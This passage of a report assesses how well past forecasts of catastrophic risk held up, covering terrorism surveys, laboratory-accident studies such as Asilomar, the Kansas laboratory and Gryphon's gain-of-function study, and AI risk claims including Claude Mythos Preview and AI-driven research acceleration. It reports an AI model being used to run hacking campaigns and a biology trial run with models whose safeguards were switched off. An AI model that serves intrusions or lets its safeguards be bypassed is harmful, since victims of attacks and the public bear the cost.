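These forecasts cannot be scored on most criteria, because an attack that has not happened has no cause or conditions to compare with the prediction.

| Question | Lugar survey, 2005 | Commission, 2008 | Boddie and colleagues, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of harm | Not checkable | Not checkable | Not checkable |
| Cause | Not checkable | Not checkable | Not checkable |
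| Size or probability | Brier score 0.11, or 0.21 with Ghouta | Above 0.25, ignoring the condition | 0.33 |
| Timing | No qualifying attack by 2015 | None by the end of 2013 | None known by August 2025 |
| Conditions of use | Not checkable, but wrong if Ghouta counts: a state attacked | Not checkable | Not checkable |
| Did anyone act on it? | Partly right: policymakers cited it, with unclear effect | Partly right: attention, but less action than it wanted | Not checkable |

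Researchers at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory describe an expert elicitation as a record of current knowledge, "no matter how poor or uncertain it may be". It can show what specialists believe, which dangers they rank highest and where they disagree. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) adds that elicitation can refine experts' estimates, but that no one can validate them against attacks that have never happened. The same limit applies to the forecasts of AI-assisted epidemics in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

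Like the interwar experts who overestimated bombing, Lugar's 85 respondents had mostly read about the same few incidents. Polling another thousand experts would therefore measure average expert opinion more precisely but would not bring that average any closer to the true risk.

Some answers may not be estimates, because people often say "fifty-fifty" when they mean that they have no idea. More than 30 percent of Lugar's respondents put the risk of a dirty bomb between 50 and 60 percent, and Booker and colleagues found that answers in that range were unusually common in the survey. Including such answers makes the average too high for any event that is really rare.

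Past frequencies can provide a check on expert estimates. *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (2012) fitted statistical curves to about four decades of terrorist attacks. It estimated a chance of about 2.3 percent that such a record would include a chemical or biological attack as deadly as those of September 11, 2001. Such an attack would be far larger than the one Lugar asked about, and the method assumes that the future will resemble the past. But an expert who gives a much higher figure for an attack of that size should be able to explain what has changed.

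The mean of 57.5 percent is the least useful figure to report when answers run from 1 to 100 percent, because it hides the fact that the group does not know the answer. A ministry should first work out whether it would make the same decision at 1 percent as at 50, since it would then not need to settle the dispute. Otherwise, it can ask the experts to estimate each step of an attack separately. One expert might think there is a 50 percent chance that a capable group will try and a 2 percent chance that it will then succeed, which makes 1 percent overall. Another might put those chances at 90 and 60 percent, which makes 54 percent overall. These two disagree mainly about how hard the weapon is to make and use, and people who have worked in laboratories know more about that than former defence secretaries do.

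## Estimates of laboratory accidents

Laboratory accidents should be easier to estimate than attacks, because an assessor can ignore motives and concentrate on equipment, procedures and mistakes. Biologists made a famous early attempt to estimate accident risks in February 1975, when about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They discussed recombinant DNA, a new method of joining genes from different species and copying them in bacteria.

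### Asilomar

Some of this research had already stopped because a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg had called for a pause in July 1974. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) reports that the participants feared altered bacteria might escape and cause disease or disrupt an ecosystem. DNA from mammals could contain hidden viruses that infect people. Other experiments might spread resistance to antibiotics or give a harmless microbe the gene for a toxin.

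Nobody could put a probability on any of this, and the organisers admitted that their estimates would be "difficult and intuitive at first". They graded experiments instead, and matched each grade with precautions:

| Risk | Typical experiments | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining genes of bacteria that already exchange them in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking |
| Low | New combinations unlikely to be more harmful than the original organism | Restricted access, no pipetting by mouth, safety cabinets for work that creates airborne droplets |
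| Moderate | Most work with genes from animal viruses or mammals | Gloves, low air pressure to keep air from flowing out, weakened bacteria |
| High | Work that might create a severe danger to people or the environment | Airlocks, showers, treated waste and exhaust air, rigorously tested bacteria |

The 1975 "Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules" recommended postponing a few experiments, including copying genes from highly dangerous microbes. Its precautions relied heavily on using bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory, which the conference participants thought could make the work safer by many orders of magnitude. They also wrote that many of the hazards might prove less serious or less likely than they suspected.

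The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the grades into rules for its grant holders in 1976. Later evidence was mostly reassuring. The usual host, a laboratory strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli*, did not settle in the intestines of volunteers who swallowed it. NIH scientists put the DNA of a mouse virus into the same strain and found it far less infectious to mice than the virus itself. NIH began to loosen the rules in 1978 and within a few years had exempted most experiments.

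The strict rules probably weren't what prevented a disaster in ordinary experiments, because thousands of laboratories worked without them after they were relaxed, and no epidemic is known to have resulted. This reasoning doesn't extend to the experiments that the participants wanted to postpone, because scientists have continued to do the most dangerous work under tight containment, if at all.

The organisers of the Asilomar conference deliberately kept two subjects off the agenda: the use of recombinant DNA for weapons and the alteration of human genes. The conference seems too cautious about the risks it graded, but it left out a danger that already existed, because the Soviet Union was then setting up a secret programme to develop germ weapons with the new genetics.

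### Two answers for one laboratory in Kansas

Thirty-five years later, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) did try to calculate the probability of an accident. It wanted to replace the ageing animal-disease laboratory on Plum Island, off New York, with a larger one in Manhattan, Kansas, in cattle country. The main worry was foot-and-mouth disease, which rarely infects people but spreads very easily among cattle and pigs. The United States has been free of it since 1929. Congress withheld construction money until DHS had assessed the risk at the site and the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, had reviewed the result.

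DHS at first planned to study almost only virus carried by the wind. According to the National Academies, the reviewers persuaded it to add wastewater, solid waste and contaminated objects because the virus had recently escaped from laboratories by such routes.

In 2010 DHS concluded that the laboratory would bring "extremely low risk" compared with the chance of the disease arriving from elsewhere. It had not estimated that other chance. It had also listed the risks of different accidents without adding them up over the building's life. The reviewers did the addition, as the National Academies' *Overall Assessment, Findings, and Concluding Remarks* explains. DHS's own numbers implied a chance of nearly 70 percent that an escape would infect animals outside within 50 years, at a cost of $9 billion to $50 billion. The yearly probability is

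1 − (1 − 0.70)^(1/50) ≈ 0.024

or 2.4 percent, which is about one outbreak every 42 years.

The reviewers thought the true risk could be even higher. DHS had left out the daily washing of animal pens, which throws virus into the air, and the veterinary clinics next door, where sick and susceptible animals would gather. It had also assumed that officials could cull between 120 and 720 herds a day during an outbreak.

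DHS revised the study in 2012 and put the chance of a release at 0.11 percent over 50 years, or about 1 in 46,000 a year. This lowered the yearly estimate by a factor of about 1,100. The real gap is wider, because the earlier estimate was for outbreaks and the 2012 estimate was for releases, some of which would cause no infections.

In its *Evaluation of the Updated Site-Specific Risk Assessment* (2012), the National Research Council praised the new methods and the building's design but rejected the "vanishingly small" risk estimates as inconsistent with experience of complex industrial systems. It said the study was not a sufficient basis for judging the laboratory.

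### Which inputs moved the result

The 2012 study used event trees, a form of probabilistic risk analysis. In an event tree, the chain of events branches at each safeguard, depending on whether the safeguard works or fails. Analysts also work out how much virus would remain at the end of each path.

An invented example shows how much one input can matter. Suppose workers enter rooms of infected cattle 1,000 times a year, and their masks fail on 2.5 percent of visits. One failure in ten leaves virus in the worker's nose, washing and quarantine fail one time in 100, and one carrier in ten then infects a cow:

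1,000 × 0.025 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0025 outbreaks a year

That is a 12 percent chance over 50 years. If the masks fail on 75 percent of visits, the chance is 98 percent.

Both mask figures come from the dispute. DHS assumed a failure rate of 2.5 percent and cited a study of people wearing masks in New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina, but the study's actual rate was about 75 percent, according to the National Research Council. Trained laboratory staff would surely do better than that, but the study gave no support for 2.5 percent. These were the reviewers' main objections to the inputs:

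| Input | What DHS assumed in 2012 | Objection | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask use | Everyone near infected animals wears one | Foot-and-mouth laboratories elsewhere do not require it | Too low |
| Badly fitting masks | Fail a tenth as often as in a published study | Little evidence for the reduction | Too low |
| Virus in a spill | 36,000 infectious units per millilitre | At least 100 times too little for the commonest work | Too low |
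| Human error | In at least one pathway, several times rarer than among similar workers | Little justification | Too low |
| Earthquakes | Slow shaking, which mainly affects tall buildings | The laboratory is low, so the hazard is about 20 times too likely | Too high |
| Tornadoes | All the virus escapes in the strongest winds | Ignores the strength of the building | Too high |

Mask use was the most important change the reviewers could trace, because workers without masks had accounted for about half of the 70 percent. But the reviewers also cited experiments in which showering and changing clothes were enough to keep people from carrying the virus to other animals. If that holds in general, the 2010 figure overstated this risk, and DHS corrected it by adding a mask rule that laboratories would not need.

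Because the inputs are multiplied together, small biases in the same direction quickly produce a large error. If four inputs are each ten times too low, the result is 10,000 times too low. DHS also treated all the events as independent, although a tired worker who forgets the mask may also rush the shower.

In 2010 DHS and its reviewers had agreed that human error was the most likely cause of an escape, but in 2012 DHS estimated that earthquakes and tornadoes were about 20 times as likely to release virus as all the mistakes and breakdowns in daily work. This implies that mistakes and breakdowns had about a 0.005 percent chance of causing a release over 50 years, or one such laboratory in 19,000. An official at Kansas State University, which is next to the site, gave a similar figure of 0.008 percent in KCUR's *Latest NBAF Report Cuts Risk Of Pathogen Release* (2012).

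Part of the fall in the estimate may be real, since the architects had by then designed a stronger building. The reviewers' instructions barred them from making their own assessment, so they could not offer a better number. A rough check comes from Plum Island, where the virus escaped from the laboratory in 1978 and infected cattle in pens outside. This was the only known escape in 56 years of work, from 1954 to 2010, which is a rate of about 1.8 percent a year. That rate is probably too high for Kansas, because Plum Island was an older building with weaker air filtering, but the Kansas building would have to be about 800 times safer to justify the 2012 estimate.

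### Gryphon's study of risky virus research

In 2011 the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier announced that he had altered H5N1 bird flu, which kills about 60 percent of people known to have caught it, so that it could spread among mammals. This is gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities. After the US government paused funding for some of this work in 2014, NIH hired the consultancy Gryphon Scientific to assess it. The firm's report, *Assessing the Risks and Benefits of Conducting Research on Pathogens* (2016), covered laboratory accidents, attacks on laboratories, misuse of published results, and the benefits of the research.

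The technical appendix, republished as Gryphon Scientific's *Supplemental Information* (2024), models accidents such as a tube leaking in a centrifuge. Interviews with researchers suggested that a laboratory runs its centrifuge 125 to 1,250 times a year, with 1 to 10 millilitres of liquid containing between 100 and 100 million infectious units per millilitre. Between two billionths and six millionths of the spilled material becomes airborne. About 0.05 infectious units reach the air with middle values, which usually means none, and about 5,900 with the worst values. A typical spill is therefore harmless, and nearly all the danger comes from rare spills in which several values are high at once. To capture these, Gryphon used Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeats the accident many times with values drawn at random from each range.

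Some of the ranges were very wide. For ventilation fans, a source from nuclear power stations gave a failure rate below 0.015 percent a year, while one written for fusion research implied 23 percent. Gryphon used the whole range, which honestly reflected the uncertainty but meant that the data did little to narrow its estimate.

Gryphon also took measurements of filters and masks from DHS's 2012 Kansas study, but not its conclusions, and accounted separately for workers who forget their masks. However, the National Research Council had warned that the mask data came from controlled tests that ignored factors such as head movement, and Gryphon used these data for the favourable end of its range.

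### The dispute over human error

Gryphon sorted mistakes into slips of the hand, failures to follow rules, and errors from lack of knowledge. It found no comprehensive study of how often people make these mistakes in biological laboratories, so it used error rates from transport, chemical plants and nuclear power.

Lynn Klotz, a biochemist at the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation who opposes nearly all research of this kind, objected that better data existed. *Human error in high-biocontainment labs* (Klotz 2019) examined two sets of American incident reports, in which human error caused 594 of 749 incidents (79 percent) and 86 of 128 (67 percent).

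These figures show that better buildings alone will not prevent escapes. But they cannot replace Gryphon's borrowed rates, because they give the share of incidents that people caused, not how often people err. If workers dropped 50 dishes, their error rate depends on how many they carried, which nobody counted. Klotz avoids this problem in his own estimates by counting infections per laboratory per year.

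Undark's *The Challenges of Calculating a Lab Leak Risk* collects the competing results. Gryphon expected American influenza and coronavirus laboratories to produce an accidental infection every 3 to 8.5 years, with about a 1 in 250 chance that it would start a pandemic. Converted to average waiting times, the estimates are:

| Estimate | Event | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| Gryphon | A pandemic from any American influenza or coronavirus laboratory | 750 to 2,100 years |
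| Klotz | A pandemic from any laboratory doing work like Fouchier's | About 210 years |
| Marc Lipsitch and Tom Inglesby, 2014 | A pandemic from one laboratory working on a virulent, transmissible influenza virus | 1,000 to 10,000 years |
| Fouchier's reply | An outbreak from one such laboratory | More than 33 billion years |

Klotz's figure appears to combine a 16 percent chance that one of 14 laboratories releases the virus within five years with a 15 percent chance that a release starts a pandemic. This comes to one pandemic per laboratory every 2,900 years, well within the range given by the infectious disease specialists Lipsitch and Inglesby. Klotz took part of his 15 percent from work by Lipsitch, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent.

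Fouchier argued that the others had ignored the extra precautions in laboratories like his. Those precautions may reduce the risk, but not by a factor of millions. SARS viruses alone have escaped from laboratories at least five times in about 20 years. An estimate as low as his usually comes from multiplying the safeguards' probabilities of failure as if one failure never made another more likely, the same fault the reviewers found in the Kansas study.

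Gryphon distrusted the absolute figures. Ritterson and Casagrande (2017) explain in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* that missing data forced the company to give a relative measure of risk. Casagrande's (2016) slides, *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, also describe the aim as finding the change in risk between altered and natural strains. This approach is sensible when data are poor, because if workers spill things ten times as often as Gryphon assumed, the risk rises for both strains and the ratio between them stays about the same. But a government needs the absolute risk to decide whether the riskier experiment is safe enough to fund.

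The study was more than 1,000 pages long. Baruch Fischhoff, a psychologist who advised on the process, called it conscientious but "essentially unauditable". Rocco Casagrande, Gryphon's co-founder, later agreed that it was too complex and wondered whether two pages would have done more good.

### How pathogens have escaped

Known escapes can show whether the models included the right accidents. In April 1979 anthrax spores from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people. A former deputy head of the Soviet programme said that workers had removed a clogged air filter and nobody had replaced it. Gryphon listed a forgotten filter among the possible failures but treated total filter failure as rare, citing an Australian laboratory that had no complete blowouts in 6,643 filter-years. That record is also compatible with a rate of one blowout every 2,200 filter-years, at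 which a country with 2,200 filters would average one a year.

Laboratory workers caught SARS in Singapore and Taipei in 2003 and in Beijing in 2004. The Singapore researcher had handled a sample of another virus without knowing that it also contained the SARS virus. The Beijing scientists were working with incompletely inactivated virus. They infected others, and one person died.

In August 2007, foot-and-mouth disease appeared on farms near Pirbright in southern England, where a government institute and a vaccine company shared a site. Investigators concluded that live virus had probably leaked from old, damaged drains into the soil, and that vehicles had carried contaminated mud off the site. DHS's first plan for its Kansas laboratory, less than three years later, probably gave this route little consideration.

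In 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) may have exposed dozens of its staff to live anthrax that they believed was dead. Later that year, its scientists mixed up two sets of samples and sent live Ebola virus to a less secure laboratory. Nobody fell ill. Over 12 years, a military laboratory had also sent live anthrax to almost 200 other laboratories because its staff believed they had killed the bacteria.

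In Beijing and in the three American cases, people believed the microbes were dead, so they had little reason to take the strictest precautions. Precise failure rates for masks and filters are little help in predicting such accidents. Klotz found that nobody routinely collected the data needed to calculate how often inactivation fails. These cases show how microbes can escape, but they can't be used to calculate how often it happens because they leave out the laboratories where nothing went wrong.

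The accident rate is hard to determine because laboratories have reasons not to report accidents. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories*, a review from September 2026, concludes that the number of accidents is probably underestimated, since reporting is often not mandatory and there is no penalty for failing to report. *Improving U.S. Biosafety and Biosecurity* proposes an anonymous reporting system like the one American pilots use for near misses. With a full record of infections, researchers could already test Gryphon's forecast, which implies between one and three infections in the decade since 2016.

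### COVID-19 and the score sheet

At the start of 2026, official bodies still disagreed about the origin of COVID-19. The CIA said in January 2025, with low confidence, that a research-related origin was more likely than a natural one. The FBI and the US Department of Energy also favoured a laboratory accident, while several other American agencies favoured natural infection. The White House endorsed the laboratory explanation in April 2025. In June, the World Health Organization's advisory group found that the available evidence suggested the virus came from animals, but said it could not rule out a laboratory origin because China had not supplied the information it needed. China rejects the laboratory explanation.

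Worldwide forecasts of a laboratory-caused pandemic cannot be scored for the period that includes COVID-19 while its origin is unknown. Suppose that in 2015 someone gave a 2 percent chance of such a pandemic within ten years. The Brier score would be 0.0004 if COVID-19 came from nature and 0.96 if it came from a laboratory. A scorer could average the two, weighted by the likelihood of each origin, but the result would depend mostly on the scorer's opinion about the origin. This problem does not affect Gryphon's estimate, which covered only American laboratories.

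The Kansas forecasts will take longer to check. The laboratory officially opened in May 2023. Even if the 2010 estimate was right, there would be a 93 percent chance of no outbreak in the first three years of work with the virus.

| Question | Asilomar, 1975 | Kansas, 2010 and 2012 | Gryphon, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of harm | Wrong so far: no known epidemic from such work | Not checkable yet | Not checkable: no full record of infections |
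| Cause | Not checkable | Not checkable yet | Not checkable |
| Size or probability | Not addressed | Not checkable yet | Not checkable |
| Timing | Not addressed | Not checkable yet | Not checkable |
| Conditions of use | Partly right: research and industry, but also secret weapons work | Not checkable yet | Not checkable |
| Did anyone act on it? | Right: rules, later relaxed | Right: Congress withheld money, and DHS redid the study | Partly right: funding resumed with new reviews |

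NIH resumed funding gain-of-function research in 2017, with officials conducting reviews in private. Daniel Rozell, who studies risk analysis, told Undark that the outcome differed so little from the starting point that the study might have been a "fig leaf".

In May 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop funding dangerous gain-of-function research in China and some other countries, and to suspend it elsewhere until the White House had written a new policy. The White House missed the order's 120-day deadline. The order defines dangerous research by its possible results, such as making a pathogen more transmissible, and sets no limit on the probability of an accident. This makes it closer to Asilomar's grades than to Gryphon's calculations. Officials can apply the definition without settling the dispute over error rates, but laboratories cannot tell from it how safe an experiment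 must be before it may go ahead.

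## AI risk assessments old enough to check

Assessments of AI are more recent than those of bombs, missiles and laboratories, but some are now old enough to compare with what happened. They cover how well a model does on a test, what a person can do with its help, and how much harm follows. Forecasters have often overestimated some of these and underestimated others.

### The 2018 report on malicious use

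In February 2017, specialists in AI safety, drones, computer security and counterterrorism met in Oxford to discuss how criminals, terrorists and governments might misuse AI. A year later, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) described 19 kinds of misuse. It covered only technology that already existed or was plausible within five years. Its main argument was that AI would do work that had required skilled people, so more attackers could carry out an attack and repeat it against more targets.

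They gave no probabilities and warned that their scenarios were not "definitive forecasts". A scorer can check whether and when each misuse appeared, but not whether the group was overconfident. The five years ended in February 2023, but the score sheet allows 30 percent more time for a "partly right", which extends the period to August 2024. The four scenarios scored here are among the most prominent, and they are too few and too selectively chosen to give a success rate for all 19.

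The first is spear phishing, which means tricking someone with a message written specifically for them. Attackers used to choose between sending a few convincing messages and sending many crude ones. Brundage and colleagues expected AI to let them send many convincing ones, and cited researchers who had already built a program that wrote tailored tweets. In a 2024 experiment by Fred Heiding and colleagues, 54 percent of recipients clicked on a link in emails that an AI system had researched and written by itself. Emails by human experts did equally well, and generic emails got 12 percent. The percentages are rough because there were only 101 volunteers, but the predicted method clearly works. Nobody knows how much fraud it has added, because victims can rarely tell whether a person or an AI wrote a message.

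The group also expected realistic fake videos of political leaders, and thought a chatbot might eventually pose as another person in a video call. In March 2022, hackers posted on a news site a fake video of President Zelensky telling Ukrainian soldiers to surrender. The video was crude and fooled few people. In January 2024, an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video meeting in which all the other participants were fake. Evidence of political damage is harder to find. The Alan Turing Institute found no evidence that AI-generated disinformation had measurably changed the result of the 2024 US presidential election, mainly because so little data existed.

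None of the 19 scenarios mentions fake pornography, which was the most common use of the technology from the start. When the company Deeptrace counted fake videos online in 2019, 96 percent were pornographic, and nearly all of those showed women.

Automated hacking took more than five years to arrive. One of the 2018 stories features "WannaLaugh", a program that uses AI to find new flaws, infects hundreds of millions of devices and makes tens of millions of people pay €300 each. Nothing like it has happened. The first well-documented large case of AI-run hacking came in September 2025, when a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used the company's model Claude against about 30 organisations. According to Anthropic, the model did 80 to 90 percent of the work, but only a few break-ins succeeded. AI-assisted attacks then rose sharply in autumn 2026. The prediction was right about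 the kind of attack but, if the five-year limit counts as a deadline, at least two and a half years too early.

A survey that Brundage's group cited was much less accurate. Cylance, a company that sold AI-based antivirus software, polled people at a hackers' conference in 2017, and 62 percent of respondents thought attackers would use AI within 12 months.

The last scenario is terrorism with drones and other robots. Brundage's group noted that the Islamic State had already attacked with hobby drones, so they deserve little credit for predicting more such attacks. Their new claim was that AI would let one person launch many drones at once, or let a robot find its own victim. The Ukrainian and Russian armies have since fitted drones with software that keeps tracking a target when jamming cuts the pilot's signal, but no terrorist group appears to have used an autonomous swarm.

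### GPT-2 and the first staged release

One of the 2018 recommendations was that researchers assess the risks of some work before publishing it. Several members of the group worked at OpenAI, and in February 2019 the company tried this with GPT-2, a program that could continue a piece of text for several paragraphs. OpenAI withheld the full version because of "concerns about malicious applications". The applications it listed were misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or fake posts on social media, and automated spam and phishing.

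OpenAI first released a version of GPT-2 less than a tenth the size of the full model, followed by two larger ones. In November 2019 it released the full model and reported that it had found no strong evidence of misuse. Some researchers had accused the company of exaggerating the danger for publicity.

The delay in releasing the full-size GPT-2 probably didn't prevent misuse, because two recent graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own version in August 2019. They estimated that anyone could train it for about $50,000. No wave of fake news followed, probably because GPT-2 wasn't good enough to save a propagandist much work.

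The listed misuses did appear with better models. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had shut down five covert propaganda campaigns, run from Russia, China, Iran and Israel, that used its models to write posts and comments. None had gained much of an audience. OpenAI had identified real dangers but attributed them to the wrong model, about five years early.

### The 2022 tournament

The 2018 group and OpenAI gave no numbers, so their confidence can't be scored. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. In it, 89 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) and 80 experts gave numerical forecasts on hundreds of questions about threats to humanity. They worked alone at first, then in teams whose members tried to persuade each other.

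By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI in fact achieved:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3 percent | 21.4 percent |
| MMLU, multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 7.2 percent | 25 percent |
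| QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1 percent | 43.5 percent |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3 percent | 8.6 percent |

Treating each row as a forecast of an event that happened gives Brier scores of 0.82 for the superforecasters and 0.58 for the experts. A constant forecast of 50 percent would score 0.25. But all four results came from the same rapid improvement in language models, so the errors are closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones.

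The participants overestimated progress in some technologies. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to become much cheaper than it did. Correcting every forecast towards faster progress would have made these forecasts less accurate.

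Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did no better than two mechanical rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of many forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was no evidence that it beat the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that the rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The rules' success is therefore weak evidence that extending the trend would have predicted the surprises in AI.

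The organisers had also hoped to learn whose views on catastrophe to trust, but participants' accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no relation to their estimates of long-term risk. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance that natural or engineered pathogens would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.012 percent. The biological-risk experts' median was 1.01 percent, about 84 times as high. Only seven of those experts completed the final survey. Williams, who wrote up the biological-risk results, cautions that they were not a representative sample, because the organisers had recruited partly among people already working on existential risk.

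### Biological risk: the test, the laboratory and the epidemic

In a later study, from 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute directly asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading forecasters how AI's abilities would change the risk of a human-caused epidemic. The median expert put the chance of such an epidemic in 2028, accidental or deliberate, killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3 percent. The estimate rose to 1.5 percent if AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which consists of questions about experiments that have gone wrong.

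Most participants did not expect AI to reach that level until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had reached it by April 2025, within months of the survey. Their capability forecast was therefore too late by at least five years.

The forecast of harm can't be scored before the end of 2028, and even then the result will be weak evidence of its accuracy. A year without such harm is almost equally likely whether the annual risk is 0.3 percent or 1.5 percent. If the risk stayed constant, a hundred such years in a row would be only about 3.4 times as likely at the lower rate (0.997¹⁰⁰ ÷ 0.985¹⁰⁰).

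If nothing happens in 2028, precautions could also be the reason. The experts put the risk at 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus. Their estimate fell to 0.4 percent if AI companies also made their safeguards harder to bypass and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders.

A laboratory trial has tested the step between answering questions and causing an outbreak. In 2025 the non-profit organisation Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks and the necessary materials to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a harmless virus. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use AI models, some with their biological safeguards switched off. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, compared the results with forecasts by 77 people:

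| Share of novices who completed all three tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8 percent | 16 percent |
| Median virologist | 30 percent | 40 percent |
| Median of all forecasters | 12 percent | 27 percent |
| Actual result | 6.6 percent | 5.2 percent |

The forecasters expected AI to more than double the success rate, but in the trial it made no detectable difference. Only about five people in one group and four in the other succeeded, so the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. The trial also tested the models of mid-2025, which are far weaker than those of late 2026.

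Forecasters underestimated how soon AI would match virologists on the virology test, but overestimated how much it would help a beginner in the lab. Cell cultures die for reasons a novice may not notice or be able to describe to a chatbot. The superforecasters came closest on how much AI would help beginners, although they had been the less accurate group on AI's test scores in 2022. That may reflect skill, but a general tendency to doubt AI would produce the same pattern.

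The two studies' forecasts are also hard to reconcile. According to the first, the risk would rise to about 1.5 percent once AI matched the virologists. The second began after that had happened, yet its median forecast for 2028 was still 0.3 percent, even though it defined an outbreak slightly more broadly. The studies had different participants, so this doesn't prove inconsistency, but it is a reason to be careful with answers of the form "if AI could do this, the risk would be five times as high". Parry and colleagues report that after learning the trial's results, 26 of 65 forecasters lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2 percent.

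### Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it was too good at hacking for a general release. The company gave it only to selected organisations so that they could fix their software first. Some people suspected, as they had with OpenAI in 2019, that the company was calling its product dangerous to advertise it.

Anthropic had claimed that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at finding software flaws and at writing exploits, the programs that take advantage of them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examines the public evidence for both claims. On an index built from about 15 hacking tests, which mostly measure exploit writing, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Sceptics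 who had found the two models equally good were often looking at results for an earlier version of Mythos Preview, or at tests so easy that both models got nearly full marks.

The evidence about finding flaws is weaker. At 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May was 262 percent above the 2025 level. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, and a search on that scale with an older model might also have found many of these flaws. The programmers who maintain curl, a heavily checked tool for transferring data, had already used other AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that the new model was better mostly because it raised fewer false alarms and judged more accurately which flaws were serious.

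Tests by the British government's AI Security Institute also supported the claim of a real advance. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a significant improvement in multi-step simulated attacks. But Quinn reported for the news site DIGIT that the institute could not determine from these tests whether the model could break into well-defended systems.

Anthropic was therefore right about the model's ability to produce exploits, but its claim about finding flaws remains uncertain. Anthropic also implied that a general release would have led to serious attacks, which can't be checked because the restriction was meant to prevent them. Sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 had gone on sale without a catastrophe, but that comparison would be more informative if the two models had been equally capable. The attacks of autumn 2026 don't resolve the question either,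 because British officials traced them largely to cheap open models.

### How fast AI speeds up AI research

Anthropic also publishes regular reports on the risks of its models. One subject is how much AI speeds up the development of the next AI. Faster development leaves less time to examine each model before a stronger one replaces it, though it is not a harm in itself.

In its public report of August 2026, the company said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its safety policy set the threshold at a doubling of the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less certain in a private version of the report. There, the company put its central estimate just below two and considered this more likely too high than too low, but also called it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR, a non-profit organisation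 that evaluates AI models, calculated from one of the private indicators that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from July's models was low. But it found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, and thought the public report had understated the acceleration. Describing the pace as "about two" would have been more accurate than saying it had not yet reached two, because nobody could measure it precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from two.

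METR's estimate for October is uncertain. Most of its team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times. Estimates based on test scores alone ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on assumptions about how hard the tests were. The team subjectively attributed roughly 80 percent of the increase in speed to AI.

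Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR also worked from records and interviews and did not try the unreleased models itself. Anthropic had a reason to report rapid progress, which appeals to investors, but also a reason not to report crossing a threshold, which brings obligations. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Anthropic wrote in an early November filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. An amended filing of November 10 declared the threshold met, based on what the company expected from future models.

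The outsiders' record is mixed too. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* objected that Anthropic's February 2026 report overlooked the possibility that AI would substantially accelerate research before it could do the research entirely by itself. This was a good warning, but independent observers also underestimated the size of the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

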